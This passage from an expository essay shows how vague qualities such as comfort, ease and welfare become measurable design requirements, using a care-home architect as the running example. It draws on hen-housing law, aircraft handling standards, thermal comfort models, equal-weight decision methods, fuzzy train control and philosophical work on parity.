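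Nobody should ruin a month of evenings in a care home to run this experiment, but the architect can learn from making an improvement instead. She could borrow a ramp for the summer and see whether Ruth goes out. If Ruth does, the steps were probably part of the reason she stayed in. If she doesn't, the architect learns less, because a ten-year habit may take more than a summer to change.

The architect can also ask Ana which of her own actions she regards as mistakes. This is probably the best evidence available, but people's views of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and Ana may answer differently at night than at breakfast. Giving the breakfast answer more weight is a judgement about Ana's interests, and the architect should write it down where Ana can read it and disagree.

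### Signs of bad answers

A few checks can catch many faults in the answers before anyone uses them in a design. In a survey of 1,276 Slovenian adults on children's health, the researchers included three pairs of conditions in which one was plainly better. They removed 202 responses from people who got at least two wrong or answered too fast.

| What the architect sees | What may have caused it | What she can do |
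|---|---|---|
| A resident picks a plan that is worse for her in every respect | She misread the plans or stopped paying attention | Explain the plans again and repeat the question |
| She gives a different answer a week later | She has no settled preference, or something has changed | Ask what changed, and leave the pair unranked if nothing did |
| Her order changes when the method does | The method is supplying part of the answer | Use the method closest to the real decision |
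| She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | Chance, or a different respect in each comparison | Describe all three in the same respects and ask again |
| Her figure stays close to the first one mentioned | She started from that figure and adjusted too little | Start from different figures with different residents |
| She gives every plan the same mark | The scale is too coarse, or she is being polite | Switch to paired comparisons |
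| She never does something | She doesn't want it, or something prevents her | Remove the obstacle for a while |

A single odd answer means little. If residents choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, B over C 75 per cent and A over C 90 per cent, about one in nine will give circular answers by chance alone. The architect should also be slower than a survey company to discard answers. The Slovenian researchers could lose 202 responses and still have over a thousand, but a resident who fails a check because the print was too small will still live in the home.

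## Turning a felt quality into a design requirement

Suppose the residents' answers pass these checks, and nearly everyone says the garden door should be easy to open. A builder can't test for "easy", so the architect has to turn it into a requirement, such as a maximum push in newtons. She should be able to explain to Ruth where the figure came from.

### From welfare to square centimetres

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes this work as moving down a *values hierarchy*. At the top is a value, such as animal welfare. Below it are norms, which are general rules for respecting the value, and below those are design requirements. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports a lecture in which he applied this to housing for laying hens. One of his norms is that a hen should have enough living space. From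 this he derives the requirements that each hen have at least 450 square centimetres of floor and that the housing be 40 centimetres high over at least 65 per cent of its area.

Before designers can write norms, they have to decide what the value means. Van de Poel calls this *conceptualisation* in slides on the website of KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals. He distinguishes it from *specification*, which makes a value specific enough to guide decisions in a particular context. The Delft Design for Values Institute complains that his diagram of the hierarchy leaves out conceptualisation, and uses a hospital's record system to show why it matters. Designers who think of privacy as keeping out unauthorised people will decide which staff may open which fields. If they think of it as control over information about oneself, they might give access only to the patient by default,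 and either system could fully meet its own requirements.

The same choice affects the hens. If welfare means freedom from pain and fear, a large bare cage might be good enough. If it means being able to do what hens are inclined to do, such as scratching, perching and laying in a nest, a bare cage fails at any size. European law seems to have moved towards the second view. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) set these minimums:

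| Housing | Floor area for each hen | What else each hen must have |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cage (banned from 2012) | 550 cm² | food and water |
| Enriched cage | 750 cm², of which 600 cm² usable | a nest, litter and 15 cm of perch |
| Cage-free housing | about 1,110 cm² (nine hens per square metre of usable area) | a share of a nest, 250 cm² of litter and 15 cm of perch |

For comparison, a sheet of A4 paper covers 624 square centimetres. The phrase "enough living space" doesn't determine whether the figure should be 750 rather than 700 or 800, and the cost of larger cages presumably influenced the choice. But the ban on plain cages changed the norm itself, not just the figure, because a farmer can't comply by making a plain cage bigger.

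The law also had to be inexact in places. It defines litter as any crumbly material that lets hens "satisfy their ethological needs", meaning the needs behind their natural behaviour. An inspector can measure 250 square centimetres with a ruler, but has to know something about hens to judge whether the material there counts as litter.

Anyone can check a hierarchy from the bottom up by asking whether each line achieves what it is for. Would a hen with 750 square centimetres have enough space, and would a hen with enough space and a nest be doing well? A farm can meet every requirement while the answer to either question is no. People who disagree can use the same questions to find out whether they are arguing about the figure, the norm or the meaning of welfare. One listener at the lecture asked whether a designer who cares about hens should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed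 that this matters, but his method can't answer it because it starts after somebody has decided what to design. Lawmakers are now considering that decision. According to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*, 34.5 per cent of the EU's laying hens lived in enriched cages in 2025, and a leaked draft law would give their owners 12 years to get rid of the cages.

### An aeroplane that intelligent men could learn to fly

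Unlike hens, which can't tell anyone whether 750 square centimetres of space is enough, pilots can say a good deal about the aircraft they fly. Even so, engineers took more than thirty years to turn what pilots said into numerical requirements.

When the Wright brothers tried to sell their aeroplane to the American government, the handling specification required it to be simple enough for "intelligent men to become proficient in its use within a reasonable length of time". Harper and Cooper (1984), in *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, call this rather vague and say that it helped to start a long history of disputes between sellers and buyers. "Intelligent", "proficient" and "reasonable" all have borderline cases. Still, the requirement is about whether the people who will fly the aircraft can learn to do so, whereas a requirement for the floor area of a cage doesn't test how the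 hen fares in it.

Engineers wanted something they could design and measure, and many hoped it would be *inherent stability*. An inherently stable aircraft returns to steady flight after a gust even if the pilot lets go of the stick. The engineer Walter Vincenti explains in Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* that designers disagreed for decades about whether this was desirable. Some wanted a winged car that the pilot only had to steer. Others, including the Wrights, cared more about control, which tends to decrease as stability increases. Training wheels similarly make a child's bicycle steadier but harder to manoeuvre, and she takes them off once she can ride.

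The evidence that stability helped pilots was weak. The Wrights' 1903 aircraft was unstable, and so was the Curtiss Jenny, on which thousands of pilots learned to fly. In 1921 the engineer Frederick Norton and the test pilot Eddie Allen reported on two years of flight tests for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government's aeronautical research agency. As Vincenti quotes them, a pilot generally "does not know a stable from an unstable machine", and is just as happy with an unstable one if the forces on the controls are small. They also found that beginners learned as quickly in one as in the other, so stability made no difference by the standard the Wrights had to meet.

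By 1935 almost everyone disagreed with Norton and Allen. Kelly Johnson, who later became a famous aircraft designer, wrote that constantly correcting an unstable aircraft was "very nerve-wracking and tiring", and that landing one was dangerous. Vincenti thinks opinion changed mainly because flying changed. Pilots flew for longer, landed faster, sometimes flew blind through cloud, and had to take a hand off the stick to work the radio. Norton and Allen may have been right about the flying of 1921. What pilots say about an aircraft reflects the tasks they use it for, so it can go out of date even if nobody made a mistake. An architect who asks residents about a kitchen should likewise ask what they will be doing in it in ten years.

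The new consensus was that an aircraft should be somewhat stable but not too stable, and that a fighter should be less stable than a transport. A designer still couldn't tell from this how large to make the tail.

### An exact figure for something pilots ignored

An early attempt at a numerical requirement for aircraft was exact and measurable but useless. A disturbed aircraft often climbs and slows down, then dives and speeds up, in a slow oscillation that may take half a minute or more. Engineers could time this oscillation and measure how quickly it died away, so it was an obvious candidate for a requirement.

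In a 1936 NACA report, whose results Harper and Cooper reproduce, pilots graded eight aircraft from A to D for "stiffness", with A for the stiffest. Engineers graded the same aircraft on the period and damping of the slow oscillation. The two aircraft that felt least stiff had the shortest periods, even though a stiffer spring oscillates faster. The two that felt stiffest had the least damping and needed the greatest forces on the elevator, the control surface that raises or lowers the nose. Eight aircraft are too few to settle much, but the pilots' grades seem to reflect the forces they felt in their hands.

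Soon afterwards the engineer Edward Warner drew up flying requirements for the DC-4 airliner, after consulting airline pilots, engineers and researchers. NACA turned these into a list of tests, which Soule (1940), in *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, tried out on a five-seat Stinson. One item required each cycle of the slow oscillation to last at least 40 seconds, and the oscillation to shrink to a fifth of its size within four cycles. The Stinson's cycles were shorter than 40 seconds at every speed up to 140 miles an hour. Soule didn't conclude from this that the Stinson was a bad aircraft, having already warned that most of the suggested figures were unreliable because nobody had enough data on what made an aircraft satisfactory to fly.

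Later tests justified his caution by showing that the slow oscillation did not correlate with how well pilots could fly an aircraft. The oscillation was so slow that pilots corrected it as they flew. NACA left it out of its next list of requirements.

### Pounds per g

Robert Gilruth, a NACA engineer, drew up that list. In *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1943), he reports that his group had fully tested 16 aircraft of various types by 1941. They first developed instruments and test procedures to measure the characteristics on which flying qualities depend. Then they measured each aircraft and compared the results with pilots' opinions. Finally, they asked which measurements mattered to pilots, what a designer could reasonably achieve, and how features such as the size of the tail affected the results. The requirements came as close to the ideal as design methods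 then allowed, and Gilruth expected to revise them.

His best-known figures concern how heavy the controls feel. When an aircraft turns tightly or pulls out of a dive, the pilot is pressed into the seat. In level flight he feels his ordinary weight, or 1 g, and at 4 g he feels four times as heavy. *Stick force per g* is the extra pull on the stick, in pounds, that produces each additional g. Gilruth wanted the pull to be proportional to the change in acceleration, which makes it easier for a pilot to get the acceleration he wants. He then set three limits:

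- For a fighter, the force should be less than 6 pounds per g, because pilots thought anything more was heavy.
- For a transport or heavy bomber, which doesn't manoeuvre continuously, it should be less than 50 pounds per g.
- In any aircraft, the pilot should have to pull with at least 30 pounds to reach the *allowable load factor*, the greatest number of g that the structure is meant to bear.

Together these let the designer of a fighter with an allowable load factor of 9 choose any figure from about 4 to 6 pounds per g. A well-trimmed aircraft in level flight is already at 1 g with no pull, so the pilot has to add 8 g to reach 9 g. A pull of 30 pounds spread over 8 g is 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75 pounds per g, which Gilruth rounds to about 4. At the upper limit of 6 pounds per g, reaching 9 g takes a pull of 6 × 8 = 48 pounds.

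The upper limit of this band depends on what pilots called heavy, while the lower limit is meant to stop a pilot from overloading the structure by accident, so it would matter even to a pilot who loved light controls. The width of the band also depends on the strength of the aircraft. If the fighter could bear only 6 g, the lower limit would be 30 ÷ 5 = 6 pounds per g, and no figure would satisfy both requirements. For a transport built for 3 g, any figure from 15 to 50 pounds per g would be acceptable.

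Some limits came from pilots' strength rather than from opinions about feel. Gilruth allowed a pull of at most 35 pounds on a stick during landing, or 50 on a wheel, because these were 80 per cent of what a pilot could manage with one hand.

Gilruth could set the upper limit without a unit of heaviness, because force and acceleration already had units and the pilots only had to say which aircraft felt too heavy. The limit of 6 pounds per g is still more precise than "heavy", and a pilot would hardly notice the difference between 5.9 and 6.1. But somebody had compared that limit with what pilots said in the air, whereas the 40-second figure had only looked reasonable.

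The architect can treat the garden door in the same way. She fits an adjustable spring and has the residents try the door at several settings, in random order and without telling them which is which, and say which are too heavy. The spring must also be strong enough to shut the door against the wind. Suppose a spring that strong takes a push of 15 newtons to open, and the weakest resident finds anything above 20 too heavy. The architect can then specify a push of 15 to 20 newtons. If the weakest resident finds anything above 12 too heavy, no spring will do, and the architect learns before building starts that the home needs a powered door.

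### Ten ratings and three questions

An aircraft can have a good stick force per g and still be unpleasant to fly, so engineers also wanted an overall judgement. Measuring how accurately the pilot flew wasn't enough because, as Harper and Cooper explain, pilots adapt. Two aircraft may land equally close to a mark even though one is exhausting to fly, and the pilot's effort is hard to measure.

The two of them had spent years on this problem. Cooper introduced a rating scale in 1957, and in 1969 they published the joint version that most of the world adopted. Before using it, the engineers and pilots agree on a task and on two standards of performance. For a landing, they might draw a small rectangle on the runway for "desired" performance and a larger one around it for "adequate" performance. The pilot flies the task until he thinks that further attempts wouldn't change his mind, and then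 answers up to three questions:

| Question | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft controllable during the task? | 10 | go to the next question |
| Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? | 7, 8 or 9, and the aircraft must be improved | go to the next question |
| Is it satisfactory without improvement? | 4, 5 or 6, and improvement is worthwhile | 1, 2 or 3 |

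He then uses finer descriptions to choose among the remaining ratings. If every landing is inside the small rectangle but he has to compensate moderately for the aircraft's faults, he gives it a 4. If he can only keep to the large rectangle, and has to work extremely hard, he gives it a 6. He gives it a 7 if he can't perform adequately even with the greatest effort he would tolerate, but isn't in danger of losing control.

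The questions make the scale more useful than a line marked from 1 to 10. Moving from 3 to 4 changes what the engineers ought to do, while moving from 4 to 5 mostly makes it more urgent. Harper and Cooper say that a pilot who answers 3.5 or 6.5 is avoiding a decision that he is the best person to make. Averages can also hide the decision. If one pilot rates an aircraft 2 and another rates it 8, the average of 5 describes neither opinion, and the engineers should find out whether the two pilots were doing the same task.

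"Tolerable" and "satisfactory" are still vague, so the method ties each word to a definite task and checks the pilots for consistency. Harper and Cooper recommend repeating some evaluations under a different label, and expect a pilot's ratings to stay within one point of their usual value. They also advise against telling a pilot the aircraft's technical figures. A pilot who feels the nose oscillating but knows that the damping is high may blame his own technique and understate the problem.

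Pilots who have flown only one or two types need to try good and bad handling before they rate an aircraft, because they tend to judge it by what they are used to. Training makes this worse, since most pilots learn to master whatever aircraft they are given, and only test pilots are allowed to blame the aircraft. The same is probably true of someone who has struggled with heavy doors for years. Ruth may say that a door is fine because she can open it, so she should try an easy one before the architect writes down her answer.

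The pilot's comments are as important as the ratings, because they can show the engineer what to change. In the 1950s, engineers expected that a quicker response would always be better, but pilots described some very quick aircraft as oscillatory, even though these settled down well when left alone. The engineers eventually realised that they were studying the aircraft alone, while the pilots were describing how it behaved with a pilot flying it. Harper and Cooper quote a chief test pilot's rule that "the pilot is always right", but accept it only for objective pilots, since some want a particular design to succeed and others want to look skilful. With that condition, the rule is good advice for the architect too, because if a resident says that a wide, level corridor feels unsafe, measuring it again won't explain why.

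### Where the figures ran out

Requirements drawn from past aircraft can miss whatever is new about the next one. In the 1970s, designers began to put computers between the stick and the control surfaces, an arrangement called *fly-by-wire*. Several of these aircraft, including the F-18 and Tornado fighters and the Space Shuttle, had serious and sometimes dangerous handling problems that neither analysis nor ground simulators had predicted. In these cases, the pilot's corrections kept the aircraft oscillating. Harper and Cooper say the common cause seems to have been excessive delay in the complicated control systems, and that the handling criteria hadn't kept up with such systems.

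A delay of 0.15 seconds can cause trouble when a pilot is trying to hold the aircraft's nose on a point, even though pilots hardly notice it in vigorous manoeuvres. If the nose swings up and down once a second, the delay makes each correction 15 per cent of a cycle late, on top of the pilot's own reaction time. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, a push meant to stop one swing adds to the next.

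Gilruth could hardly have learned this from his 16 aircraft. Their rods and cables passed on the pilot's pull almost at once, so the delay varied too little to show how much pilots would tolerate. A correlation between opinions and measurements covers only what varied in the sample. An architect who studied twenty garden doors, all with handles, would learn nothing about how well her residents would manage with a push-button.

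In other cases the rules give no figure. Another measure of feel is how much the force on the stick changes as the aircraft moves away from the speed for which the pilot has trimmed it. This change helps warn the pilot that the aircraft is getting too slow. *Factors affecting the apparent longitudinal stick-free static stability*, by Bromfield and Gratton, compared the rules for different kinds of aircraft. For large aeroplanes, the European and American rules required a change of at least 1 pound for every 6 knots. For ordinary light aircraft, they required only that the pilot could perceive the change, and left the final judgement to the test pilot. Bromfield and Gratton calculated that in a Cessna 150, a popular training aircraft, the force with the flaps down for landing would change by only about a quarter of a pound for every 6 knots.

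Leaving this judgement to a test pilot may be reasonable, because light aircraft differ a great deal and an expert who flies one can notice faults that no rule mentions. But a test pilot may well find a change perceptible that a student in her third lesson would miss. The designer also can't check a drawing against the test pilot's opinion. If the rule relies on someone's judgement, it would be sensible to have a few ordinary pilots fly the aircraft as well.

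Inherent stability was an obvious requirement for aircraft by 1935, but engineers now deliberately make some fighters unstable so that they respond faster. Computers move the control surfaces to compensate, and as Vincenti notes, the aircraft still feels stable to the pilot. The engineers could drop the requirement safely because they knew it existed to make flying easier, and they had found another way to do that. This is a good practical reason to record the whole hierarchy. If the architect's drawings are marked only "door: 15 to 20 newtons", whoever replaces the door in thirty years won't know whether the figure was chosen to suit Ruth or to deal with the wind.

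### A vote on the temperature

Heating engineers have gone further than Gilruth and tried to predict the feeling itself. In 1970 the Danish engineer Povl Ole Fanger published a model of comfort based largely on experiments in which people, mostly students, sat in a climate chamber and voted on how they felt, from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The model uses air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, humidity, air speed, clothing and activity to estimate the difference between the heat the body produces and the heat it loses. It then converts this difference into the average vote expected from a large group, called the *predicted mean vote* or PMV.

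Individuals differ, so a second formula estimates the percentage of people who will be dissatisfied, which Fanger took to be those who would vote −3, −2, +2 or +3:

PPD = 100 − 95 × e^−(0.03353 × PMV⁴ + 0.2179 × PMV²)

At a predicted vote of 0, the exponent is 0 and the formula gives 100 − 95 = 5 per cent, so the model predicts that one person in twenty will be too hot or too cold even at the best possible temperature. At ±0.5, the exponent is about −0.057 and the percentage is 100 − 95 × 0.945, or about 10. At ±1, the percentage is about 26. The international standard ISO 7730 uses these figures to define grades of building, and its middle grade keeps the predicted vote between −0.5 and +0.5.

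This gives the architect a temperature derived from a feeling, but it is less useful for a small home than for an office block. If each of her twelve residents independently has a 10 per cent chance of being dissatisfied, the chance that all twelve are satisfied is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. And a resident who is cold today because she is thin and sits still will be cold tomorrow as well.

The model is also less reliable outside the climate chamber. In naturally ventilated buildings in warm weather, people are often comfortable at temperatures the model predicts they will find too warm. Its inputs are also harder to get right, because in a real office someone has to guess how warmly people are dressed and how active they are.

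Even someone who predicted the average vote perfectly would know little about how any one person would vote. If the votes in a room follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of one point, guessing 0 for everyone would be right only about 38 per cent of the time.

Pilots may also have been easier to design for. Harper and Cooper point out that selection and training make pilots more alike, so an aircraft that handles well for one is unlikely to handle much worse for another. The residents of a building are not selected for how warm they like it. Gilruth also needed less precision, because he was looking for a limit that most pilots would accept and could leave a wide band inside it, whereas Fanger's model has to predict how a group will feel to within half a point.

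Standards have responded by allowing for the ways in which people adapt. Since 2004, the comfort standard of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, has included a separate method for naturally ventilated rooms, where the occupants can open the windows and change their clothes. It calculates the comfortable indoor temperature from recent weather:

comfortable temperature = 17.8 + 0.31 × average outdoor temperature

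This formula gives 24 °C indoors after a spell averaging 20 °C outdoors, and about 21 °C after one averaging 10 °C. According to the standard, about 80 per cent of people should accept anything within 3.5 degrees of the result. The formula is cruder than Fanger's and does not describe the body, but it is based on people in real buildings, who dress for the season and expect to be warmer in summer.

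The architect can also reduce how much she has to predict by letting residents adjust the temperature themselves. For the bedrooms, she can require that residents be able to set their own rooms anywhere from 17 to 25 °C, using a dial they can reach and read. A builder can test that as easily as a fixed temperature. Residents can't each set the temperature of the shared sitting room, but it can be warmer in some places than in others. The architect might require the area by the window to be about 3 °C cooler than the area by the radiator, put chairs in both, and let residents choose where to sit.

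## Choosing a design when the weights are imprecise

The architect can let residents choose between a warm chair and a cool one, but she can build only one home. Suppose three plans meet every requirement on her list, and she has scored each from 0 to 10 on how well it would serve the residents' independence, safety and company.

| Plan | Independence | Safety | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 5 |
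| B | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

To choose by adding up the scores, she has to decide how much each respect counts. Suppose the residents' answers support giving independence and safety between 0.3 and 0.5 of the weight each, with the remainder for company, but nothing more precise. (Suppose too that the scores are on an interval scale, since otherwise the totals would be meaningless.) Each weighting within those limits is a sharpening of the phrase "serves the residents' interests".

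The architect doesn't have to know which weighting is right if all the acceptable ones lead to the same plan. More generally, a choice is safe to rely on if it stays the same under every acceptable way of making the concept and its weights precise.

### Testing the three plans

Write w₁ for the weight of independence and w₂ for the weight of safety, so that company gets 1 − w₁ − w₂. The totals are:

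A = 8w₁ + 6w₂ + 5(1 − w₁ − w₂) = 5 + 3w₁ + w₂

B = 5w₁ + 8w₂ + 6(1 − w₁ − w₂) = 6 − w₁ + 2w₂

C = 5

Within the limits, A scores at least 6.2 and B at least 6.1, so C loses under every weighting. The architect could have rejected C without any weights, because A gives as much company and more of the other two.

A beats B when 5 + 3w₁ + w₂ is greater than 6 − w₁ + 2w₂, which simplifies to 4w₁ − w₂ > 1. If the weight on safety, w₂, is 0.4, A is better when w₁ is above 0.35 and B is better when it is below. Since w₁ could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, neither plan passes the test.

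This calculation also helps decide what to measure next. Raising the weight of safety from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the turning point only from 0.325 to 0.375, so there is little reason to ask the residents more about safety. Asking about independence would be more useful, because if it deserves a weight of at least 0.4, A wins whatever they think about safety.

Checking a score may be even more useful. If A's score for independence should be 7, the turning point with w₂ = 0.4 rises from 0.35 to about 0.47, and B scores best under most of the acceptable weightings. The architect should probably ask a few people in wheelchairs to try a mock-up of A before interviewing anyone again.

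She can also change the plan. Suppose better lighting and a second handrail raise A's safety from 6 to 7. Its lead over B becomes 4w₁ − 1, which is positive whenever w₁ is above 0.25, so the improved plan wins under every acceptable weighting. The margin between 0.25 and the limit of 0.3 is useful because that limit is more exact than anything the residents told her.

When she runs the test, she has to compare the plans under the same weighting each time. If she worked out a range for each plan separately, she would get 6.5 to 7.5 for the improved A and 6.1 to 6.7 for B, and the overlap might make her think the choice was still open. But A has its lowest total, 6.5, when independence and safety both have a weight of 0.3, and B scores only 6.3 under that weighting.

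### Equal weights

If the architect can't improve A, she might give all three respects equal weight. The evidence for doing this is better than one might expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared human judges' predictions with those from weighted sums of the same information. He measured success by correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line match and 0 for no linear relation.

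| Prediction | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged at Illinois | .33 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .48 | .38 |
| Values an experimenter gave to ellipses | .84 | .97 | not reported |

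Equal weights beat the average judge every time. In three of the four available comparisons, they also beat weights that researchers had fitted to earlier cases, although two of those comparisons concern the same 90 students. Dawes and a colleague also tried random weights, fixing only whether each piece of information counted for or against, and on average these matched or beat the judges.

Fitted weights can do badly on new cases because they pick up accidents of the sample. According to Dawes, researchers may need 15 or 20 cases for each predictor before fitted weights do better than equal ones. The results in the table are roughly consistent with this. The patient data, where fitted weights did clearly better, had about 78 cases for each of 11 test scores, while the Illinois student data had only nine for each of ten predictors. In *Robustness of equal weights*, Cook (2013) quotes Daniel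 Kahneman's later summary that equal weights are likely to be as accurate as fitted ones for new cases. That seems right for small samples, but the patient data show that it isn't a general rule.

Dawes thinks experts are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining what they find. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features they had recorded did. He also reports a formula for marital happiness, which is how often a couple make love minus how often they argue. Of 30 happily married couples, only two argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

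This is encouraging for the architect, who has views about what matters in a home but no good way to combine them. Dawes even recommends simple sums where nobody can measure the result, as when a university wants applicants who will eventually flourish in their profession. But his figures all come from cases where somebody could. His weights also served to predict a fact, whereas the architect's represent how much each aspect of a home matters.

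Anyone using equal weights must also know which direction is better for each item and must first put the items on comparable scales. Without rescaling, adding a test score between 500 and 800 to a grade average between 3 and 4 would give a total that depends almost entirely on the test score.

The condition that causes the architect most trouble is that the items mustn't be negatively correlated, meaning that options good in one respect tend to be bad in another. Suppose one person ranks plans by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are standardised scores for quiet and company. If r is the correlation between X and Y, the correlation between the two people's totals is:

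(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

If quiet and company are uncorrelated (r = 0), the two people will mostly agree, because the correlation between their totals is 0.8, the figure Dawes gives. That correlation rises to about 0.93 if r is 0.5, but falls to 0.5 if r is −0.5. If r is −0.8, it falls to zero, so one person's total is no guide to the other's.

Designers eliminate plans that are worse in every respect early, and the remaining plans tend to be better in some respects and worse in others. The weights therefore matter more in choosing among the remaining plans than they did at the start. In the architect's case, A's and B's scores each add up to 19. If she used equal weights, she would reject C, as she already had, and A and B would be tied.

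A 1974 dispute about police bullets in Denver shows both the use and the limits of equal weights. The police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said would be better at stopping a person from firing back. Opponents said the new bullets would cause worse injuries. According to Dawes, the researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which effects mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on them. The policymakers named stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, but couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted all three equally. They found a bullet that stopped people better than the existing one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The city council accepted it.

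The new bullet was better than the old one in all three respects, so it would have scored higher with any weights. Dawes mentions in a footnote that only eight bullets weren't plainly inferior to some other, and that one of those eight would have scored highest under any weights. The choice among the eight did depend on the weights, and equal weights were less neutral than they sound. The ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so counting them separately gave two-thirds of the weight to what was nearly a single consideration. If the architect split "company" into visitors and neighbours, she would similarly double its weight without deciding that it mattered more.

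### Good enough

The architect could avoid using weights by setting a minimum for each respect and taking the first plan that meets them all. The American economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing* in the 1950s. She needs only an order in each respect and an idea of what is enough, so the method works even if her scores have no unit.

If she sets every minimum at 5, all three plans pass, and she takes whichever she drew first. That could be C, even though A is better. She can reduce this risk by asking whether some cheap change would improve the plan in one respect without making it worse in another. If she raises the minimum for independence to 6, only A passes, so the minimums can determine the choice much as weights would. Minimums can also be vague. If "safe enough" could reasonably mean any score from 6 to 7, A is safe enough under some of those cutoffs and B under all of them.

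Satisficing makes the most sense when finding another option takes a long time. Each plan may take the architect a month to draw, and a slightly better home next year may be worth less to an eighty-year-old than a good one now. Gilruth's limits on the force a fighter pilot had to apply also let designers stop searching once the force fell within them.

### Degrees of comfort

Under a minimum of 6, 5.9 fails and 6 passes, which seems wrong for a vague concept. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh of the University of California at Berkeley proposed *fuzzy sets*, which things can belong to by degrees. A *membership function* gives the degree as a number from 0 to 1. For example, the degree to which a sitting room is comfortably warm might rise steadily from 0 at 18 °C to 1 at 21 °C, so that it is 0.5 at 19.5 °C.

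Engineers at the Japanese company Hitachi used this idea to stop trains comfortably. Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara (2002), in *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control*, an English version of a 1983 paper, explain that a skilled driver stops smoothly because he changes the brake setting less often than an automatic system does. They therefore defined comfort by the time since the last change. If the driver last moved the brake by n steps, the comfort of moving it again after t seconds is:

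comfort = (t − 1) / (n/2)

The result counts as 0 during the first second and as 1 once the formula reaches 1. After a change of two steps, comfort is 0 at one second, 0.5 at 1.5 seconds, and 1 from two seconds on. After a change of four steps, it reaches 1 at three seconds.

The engineers then turned drivers' descriptions of their work into rules. Under one rule, roughly, the computer leaves the brake alone if the train is in the stopping zone and will stop well at the current setting. Under another, it moves the brake by a certain number of steps if doing so would be comfortable and give an accurate stop. Ten times a second, the computer predicts where each possible setting would stop the train, works out how well each rule applies, and follows the rule that applies best. A rule with several conditions applies only as well as its least satisfied condition.

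Suppose that leaving the brake alone would give a good stop to degree 0.25, while moving it one step would give an accurate stop to degree 0.8. The last change was two steps, 1.2 seconds ago, so comfort is 0.2. The rule for moving the brake gets the lower of 0.2 and 0.8, which is 0.2. This is less than 0.25, so the computer leaves the brake alone. At 1.5 seconds, if the predictions haven't changed, comfort is 0.5. The rule for moving the brake now gets 0.5, so the computer moves it.

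In simulations with different slopes and brakes up to 30 per cent stronger or weaker than expected, the fuzzy controller changed the brake setting about half as often as a conventional controller and stopped within ten centimetres of the target. Yasunobu and colleagues admit that the conventional controller followed a planned speed better, but passengers care little about that. The comfort result is weaker than it looks, because the engineers measured comfort by counting brake changes and didn't ask any passengers.

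Hitachi's approach went into service on the subway in Sendai, Japan. Togai (1990), in slides for a workshop, reports that the operators got permission only after 300,000 simulations and 3,000 runs with empty trains. He claims the system made stops three times as accurate and reduced power use by 10 per cent. Togai's company sold fuzzy-logic products, which is a reason for some caution about these figures, but the train runs are a better test than simulations alone.

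An obvious objection is that the degrees are themselves exact numbers that somebody set by hand, so the engineers have only replaced one arbitrary boundary with an arbitrary curve. Nobody's idea of comfort is precise enough to justify a degree of 0.5 at 1.5 seconds and 0.51 at 1.51 seconds.

The best reply is that the curve doesn't have to be right as long as the train behaves well. Suppose the engineers had set comfort after a two-step change to reach 1 at 2.5 seconds instead of 2. Comfort at 1.5 seconds would then be 0.33 instead of 0.5, which is still more than 0.25, so the computer would still move the brake. If they had chosen 3 seconds, the two rules would have tied. The engineers can try many curves and see how much the stops vary, which applies the sharpening test to the curve itself.

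This is a good defence of the train controller, because engineers can run it thousands of times and adjust it. The defence is much weaker for a home that the architect will build once. Degrees also obscure contradictions that sharpenings make clear. If "the room is comfortable" is true to degree 0.5, then so is "the room is not comfortable", and the lowest-degree rule gives 0.5 to "the room is comfortable and not comfortable", which is false on every sharpening.

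### Neither better, worse nor equal

Some acceptable weightings may still favour A and others B. As with the plans that a resident couldn't rank, this doesn't make A and B equal. If a wider gate raised A's independence from 8 to 8.1, B would still score higher when independence has a weight of 0.3 and safety 0.5.

Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options *on a par*. Besides the argument from small improvements, she uses one based on a chain of small steps. The architect could begin with a dreadful quiet plan that is clearly worse than a good sociable one, so the two are comparable. The architect then improves the quiet plan in small steps until it is very good. If no such step can make comparable plans incomparable, the improved quiet plan is still comparable with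 the sociable one.

This looks a lot like the argument about the heap of sand, and the philosopher John Broome thinks vagueness explains the hard cases. On his view, each sharpening of "better" ranks the two plans, but there is no fact about which sharpening is correct. His earlier case for this relied on a "collapsing principle", the principle that if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then it is true that A is better than B.

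Luke Elson found a counterexample to that principle. He would rather holiday in a large country than in one that isn't, but otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and France may be better than Ireland, so by the principle France is definitely better. That would make France definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, which would make France definitely not large. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson nevertheless defends Broome's conclusion without the principle. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) also casts doubt on Broome's argument, and describes a model in which some comparisons are vague and others have no ranking at all.

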